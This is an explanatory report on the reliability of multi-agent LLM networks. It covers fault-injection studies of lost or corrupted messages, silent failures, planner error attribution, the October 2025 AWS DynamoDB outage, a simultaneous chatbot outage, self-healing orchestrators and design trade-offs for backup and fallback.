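In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a message between agents goes wrong. They ran small networks of three designs more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work. In the chain, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and a decision agent gives the answer. The two-route network adds a direct link from the worker to the decision agent. In the supervised network, one supervisor assigns the work, checks the evidence and decides.

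The researchers dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted messages, or replaced them with old ones. In the main test, these faults took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. The researchers had full records of whether anything had signalled a problem for 8,335 of the failures. In 20.7% of these, no problem was signalled, and the agents carried on until the task failed.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
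|---|---|
| Evidence with required content missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence with corrupted content | 26.3% |
| Old evidence in place of new | 10.0% |
| Lost request to the worker | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

Software can easily detect a lost message because it leaves an agent with nothing to work on, but a message with some of its content missing can still look normal.

The 76.2% probably overstates how often users would get a wrong answer. On many tasks, a run counted as a success only if the expected evidence supported the answer. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required fields, and the run counted as a silent failure even though the final answer was right. An auditor might well agree with that rule, but a user might not. The overall figure of 20.7% also depends on the mix of faults the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often real failures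 are silent.

The two-route network succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the supervised network. The second route helped only when the worker had already produced good evidence. It raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the evidence got lost on its way to the verifier, but made almost no difference when the request to the worker got lost, because there was no evidence for either route to carry. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main test hit the handoff that the second route bypasses, so the 53.0% would be lower with a more even mix of faults.

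The second route also did little to reduce silent failures, and mostly removed failures that an operator would have noticed. In comparable runs with full records, it cut the failure rate from 94.6% in the chain to 32.1%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. Silent failures made up about half of the remaining failures, up from less than a fifth.

Changing the model helped much less than adding a route, because a model can't use evidence that never reaches it. In a matched set of 1,408 cases, changing the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failures, while switching to the two-route network rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%.

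An agent can sometimes recover from a lost result by retrieving the data again. On website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which the result of a tool call was lost while the worker was still browsing. In 82 of them the worker later obtained another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs in which the worker obtained no other table failed. When the worker's finished evidence was lost instead, no agent made another tool call and every run failed.

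The researchers then tested two kinds of repair on 106 failures. Resending lost requests and ignoring duplicates fixed 72. Checking the evidence and fetching it again if something was wrong fixed the other 34 and none of the 72. Retrying alone would therefore have left about a third of the failures unfixed.

Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy arrives intact. The repairs rescued all 18 runs of the chain when only the first handoff was corrupted, but none when the same fault also corrupted the new copy. The two-route network survived even when the new copy was corrupted, but it failed in all 18 runs when the fault hit both routes.

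### How much depends on the first plan?

In the networks that Zhou and colleagues tested, a request lost at the start was hard to recover later, and a bad plan might be just as hard to repair. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) studied chains in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor answers after seeing it, and a critic gives the final answer. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions.

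Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is "the strongest predictor of pipeline failure", but the paper gives no statistic comparing it with other predictors. Its rule for assigning blame also favours this conclusion. When all three agents get a question wrong, Barrak blames the planner, even though both later agents had a chance to correct the error.

The paper's accuracy figures allow a rough check:

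| Planner | First answer wrong | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 10% |

Better planners led to better final answers, but the later agents also differed between these groups. A fairer comparison uses the same three models in opposite orders. The chain that ran GPT-4o, then Claude, then Gemini got 11.9% of the questions wrong, and the reverse order got 10.0% wrong. GPT-4o's first answers were wrong about three times as often as Gemini's, so Claude and Gemini must have corrected most of its mistakes. With GPT-4o in all three roles, the chain got 23.0% wrong, so a bad start did much more harm when no stronger model came after it.

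The study also measured how often each model corrected the agent before it. Claude did so on 10.0% of questions as executor and Gemini on 1.3%. Barrak calls Gemini a weak corrector, but Gemini never followed GPT-4o directly, so it had fewer mistakes to correct.

A "plan" in this study is a first answer to a multiple-choice question, and the later agents could ignore it and solve the problem themselves. A real plan divides up the work, and if it leaves out a step, the agents that receive the other steps may have no way to notice. These results may therefore make bad plans look easier to repair than they are.

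### Redundant automation that broke a shared record

A network can fail even when every agent in it works properly, if the cloud services it runs on fail. An October 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how this can happen despite redundancy. The programs involved were conventional automation, not AI agents, but their design resembled that of many agent networks.

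AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the cause. DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services use. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produced plans for which machines should receive traffic, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, wrote those plans into the directory. Each copy ran in a separate zone so that if one stopped, the others could continue.

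On the night of 19 October, two of them collided:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran unusually slowly while writing it.
2. A second Enactor wrote a much newer plan and started deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one. Its earlier check was by now out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database in that region.

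The deletion left the system in a state that none of the three Enactors could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Restoring the directory took more than two and a half hours.

No Enactor had crashed. Running three copies protected Amazon against the loss of one, but it also made this collision possible, because all three wrote to the same record. A network with two active coordinators and a shared task list has the same weakness.

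The event produced all four outcomes. New connections to the database failed. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, but updates between regions lagged.

After engineers fixed the directory, the software that manages Amazon's servers became overloaded. It had lost its registrations with many servers and tried to renew them all. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, and the system stopped making progress. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so engineers spent another three hours limiting the incoming work and restarting machines to clear the queues.

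Agents that share a model provider could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the provider can handle 100 calls a minute, and an agent that has waited one minute for an answer gives up and resends the call. If the agents send 150 calls a minute, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After two minutes, a new call has to wait a full minute, so agents start giving up. Unless the provider cancels abandoned calls, it then uses most of its capacity on answers that no agent is waiting for, and the retries can keep the queue full even after the surge has passed.

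Automatic failover made things worse in another part of Amazon's system. Health checks failed on new servers whose network connections weren't ready yet, and the failover removed working capacity in response. Engineers eventually switched automatic failover off.

Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because an account system gave it invalid information. The site could bypass that system only if the system failed to respond.

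Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, also had a hidden dependence across regions. Because of a defect, it used a service in Virginia to check certain logins everywhere in the world. Customers who had placed their data in another region still couldn't log in that way.

### Three chatbots down at once

Using several AI companies should protect against an outage at one of them, but several can fail together. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which come from three different companies, all went down. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* (Schoon, 2026) described all three outages as confirmed. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States. OpenAI later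 marked its problem as resolved, Anthropic cited elevated errors, and Grok's operators said they were restoring service.

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies had identified no common cause. The three services may have shared a supplier that failed, or people who lost one chatbot may have moved to another and overloaded it. The overlap may also have been a coincidence.

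A simultaneous outage of all three services could be a coincidence even if it is rare, because the odds depend heavily on how often each service fails and how long it stays down. If each had 50 one-hour outages a year at random times, all three would be down together about once in 200 years. With 100 two-hour outages each, it would happen about once in six years.

The estimate of 13 minutes of provider downtime a year for the repaired example network assumed that P and Q fail independently. The September outages give reason to doubt that assumption but don't disprove it. They affected chatbots, and the services that agents call can fail separately from them.

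### Can a network repair itself?

Two systems from 2026 try to detect failures and repair them without human help. In the first, *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026), every agent has a proxy, a program that handles all its messages. The proxies have a language model review agents' work, usually from the viewpoint of another agent that depends on that work. If an agent doesn't answer in time, or its work keeps failing review, a "meta-agent" creates a replacement with revised instructions.

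The researchers tested MA-Mesh on building web and desktop applications, answering questions that require tools, and graduate-level science. They stopped each agent with 30% probability, or scrambled the instructions or output of about a fifth of the agents. Under these faults and a mixture of them, MA-Mesh scored on average 32.5 points higher than the main competing method, a network with challengers and an inspector like those Huang and colleagues had tested.

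For crashes, a simple retry is a better comparison. On desktop and web applications, the rival succeeded on only about 5% of tests when agents crashed, but retrying did almost as well as MA-Mesh:

| Fault and task | Plain retry | MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, desktop applications | 68% | 71% |
| Crash, web applications | 46% | 54% |
| Malicious instructions, desktop applications | 44% | 67% |
| Malicious instructions, web applications | 13% | 58% |

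The malicious instructions made an agent repeat itself until it timed out. A retry usually fails again because it runs the agent with the same instructions, while MA-Mesh rewrites them. Replacing an agent is therefore most useful when its instructions caused the failure.

MA-Mesh was much better at detecting crashes than subtle errors. It detected every crashed agent and 75% to 98% of those with scrambled output, but only 56% to 60% of those whose output a malicious agent had altered to mislead the network. Most real mistakes probably look more like the misleading output than like scrambled words, which are easy to recognise.

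These repairs were fairly cheap. A run cost about 17 cents and took four and a half minutes, compared with 20 cents and just over eight minutes for the rival. In a test with scrambled instructions, GPT-5.4 caught every affected agent when it did the reviews, and success rose from 65% to 75%, but the cost rose from 19 cents to $1.62.

Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail. Since every message passes through a proxy, a bug in the proxy software could stop the whole network. The replacement agent receives only the original inputs, which keeps it from inheriting its predecessor's mistakes but also discards any useful work the predecessor had done.

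The second system, described in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026), is a coordinator that matches the repair to the failure. It retries after a timeout, corrects a badly formed request, or fetches documents again if they are out of date. On 100 invented tasks with simulated tools, it succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for plain retrying, 93.8% for making a new plan after each failure, and 70.1% for no recovery.

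Choosing the right repair mattered most when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one attempt, the coordinator succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 85.3% for plain retrying. With five attempts, the figures were 100.0% and 99.2%.

Like ReliabilityBench, the simulation generated faults separately for each attempt, so retries were more likely to succeed than they would be in a real outage.

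When tools failed silently by returning plausible but wrong information, methods without a verifier delivered wrong answers between 13.2% and 17.6% of the time. The coordinator delivered no wrong answers with its verifier on. An important limitation is that the verifier checked the work against the tasks' own success criteria, which a real network rarely has.

In a small test with a live model, plain retrying, replanning and the self-healing coordinator each completed all 30 runs. In another test, the coordinator completed 30 of 30 runs with the verifier and 29 of 30 without it, a difference too small to mean much.

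The verifier also accounts for most of the extra calls. The coordinator made about 3.3 per task, compared with 2.2 for plain retrying. When faults were visible, removing the verifier saved one call per task and didn't lower the success rate, so an operator could save money by using it only where a wrong answer would have serious consequences. Suresh Babu and Agrawal don't test what happens if the coordinator itself fails.

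### What each backup needs

Other ways to recover are simpler, but each adds something new that can fail.

| Method | Outcome it addresses | What the network now also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Standby coordinator | The network stops | A current record of the work, and a reliable way to switch |
| Fallback to another model | The network stops | Another provider with spare capacity, and prompts that work on both models |
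| Varied models working together | Silent wrong work | Several providers, and a rule for combining answers |
| Planned reduced service | Overload or a hidden loss of quality | Correct detection, and agreed rules on what to drop |

A standby coordinator must know which tasks are finished and which are still under way. If C saves a record of this every ten minutes, a crash can erase up to ten minutes of updates. C2 might then repeat an action C had already taken, such as sending an email or making a payment. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, duplicate requests made every run fail until the researchers added software that ignored repeats. One way to do this is to give every action its own number, so that a tool can recognise an action it has already carried out.

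C may also be slow rather than failed. If C2 takes over and C then resumes its old plan, the two can overwrite each other's work, as the Enactors did. To prevent this, the operator can number each takeover and have the shared record reject any instruction with an older number. The record must check the number at every write, because a check made only at the start, like the one Amazon's Enactor made, can be out of date by the time of the write. The network then depends on the shared record, so the record needs backups too.

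**Fallback to another model** is harder to judge, because the second model may do the job differently. Lu and colleagues found in their replacement tests that such differences matter much more in some roles than in others.

Whether a weaker model is better than no answer depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth one unit, no answer is worth nothing, and a wrong answer costs w units. If the fallback is right with probability a, using it is worthwhile when

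a > (1 − a)w

or, equivalently, when w is less than a/(1 − a). A fallback that is right 80% of the time is worth using if a mistake costs less than four times what a right answer is worth. At 90%, the limit is nine times. A network that suggests films could use either model, but one that makes large payments should probably wait for its usual model to return.

Switching to another model doesn't help if the fault lies elsewhere, such as in a lost message or a bad document. A fallback at another company helps only if that company's service is still running. On 3 September, a service that depended on any of the three chatbots could have switched to one of the others and found it down as well.

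A network can use different models all the time instead of holding a second model in reserve. This can expose silent errors if the rule for combining answers takes disagreement into account. In the chains that Barrak tested, the one with Gemini in all three roles got 8.9% of questions wrong, slightly fewer than either of the chains that used all three models. Those chains didn't vote, so the last model's answer was always the final one. A network that votes also needs a sound rule for handling missing models, since the Hull experiment's only failure under voting came from a fallback to two replicas.

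Planned reduced service means deciding in advance what the network will stop doing when it can't do everything. During Amazon's outage, engineers slowed background jobs so that requests needing an immediate response could get through. If P can serve only some of the example network's agents, the network could use a single extractor and tell the user that the date hasn't been double-checked. Similarly, the coordinator designed by Suresh Babu and Agrawal returns a partial answer, with a note about what is missing or uncertain, when it has used up its recovery attempts and the answer is safe to give.

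This makes a hidden loss of quality visible, but only if the network detects that something is wrong. It would give no warning about an old lease that every agent accepts. False alarms can also take healthy agents out of service just when the network needs them. After its outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. Operators of agent networks could set a similar limit, for instance by letting the software replace one agent at a time and requiring it to ask a person before replacing any more.
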